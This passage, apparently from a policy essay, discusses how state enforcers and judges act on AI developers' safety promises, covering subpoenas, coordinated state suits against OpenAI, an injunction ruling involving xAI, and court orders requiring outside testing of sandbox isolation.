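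Enforcers do not have to wait for a rule. California served its subpoena about two months after the Hugging Face attack and sued about two months after that. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that eight other states filed coordinated suits on 14 October, accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing. Judges can also rule quickly. Bernal ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction 65 days after the company sued.

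These faster steps achieve less than a rule. A subpoena produces documents but does not make a model safer, and a preliminary injunction usually requires the plaintiff to show it is likely to win, which is difficult when nobody has yet interpreted the promise. A settlement requires the company's agreement, and enforcing one can take years, as the FTC found with Facebook. Speed can also favour developers. Before any judge had ruled on Colorado's law, the state agreed not to enforce it against xAI.

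An early order would last longer if it governed a practice rather than a particular model. If a judge told OpenAI to fix the sandbox it used in July 2026, the company might have replaced both the sandbox and the models by the time anyone checked. An order to have an outsider test the isolation of every sandbox before each dangerous experiment would also cover later models, and it would be specific enough to avoid the vagueness of the LabMD order.
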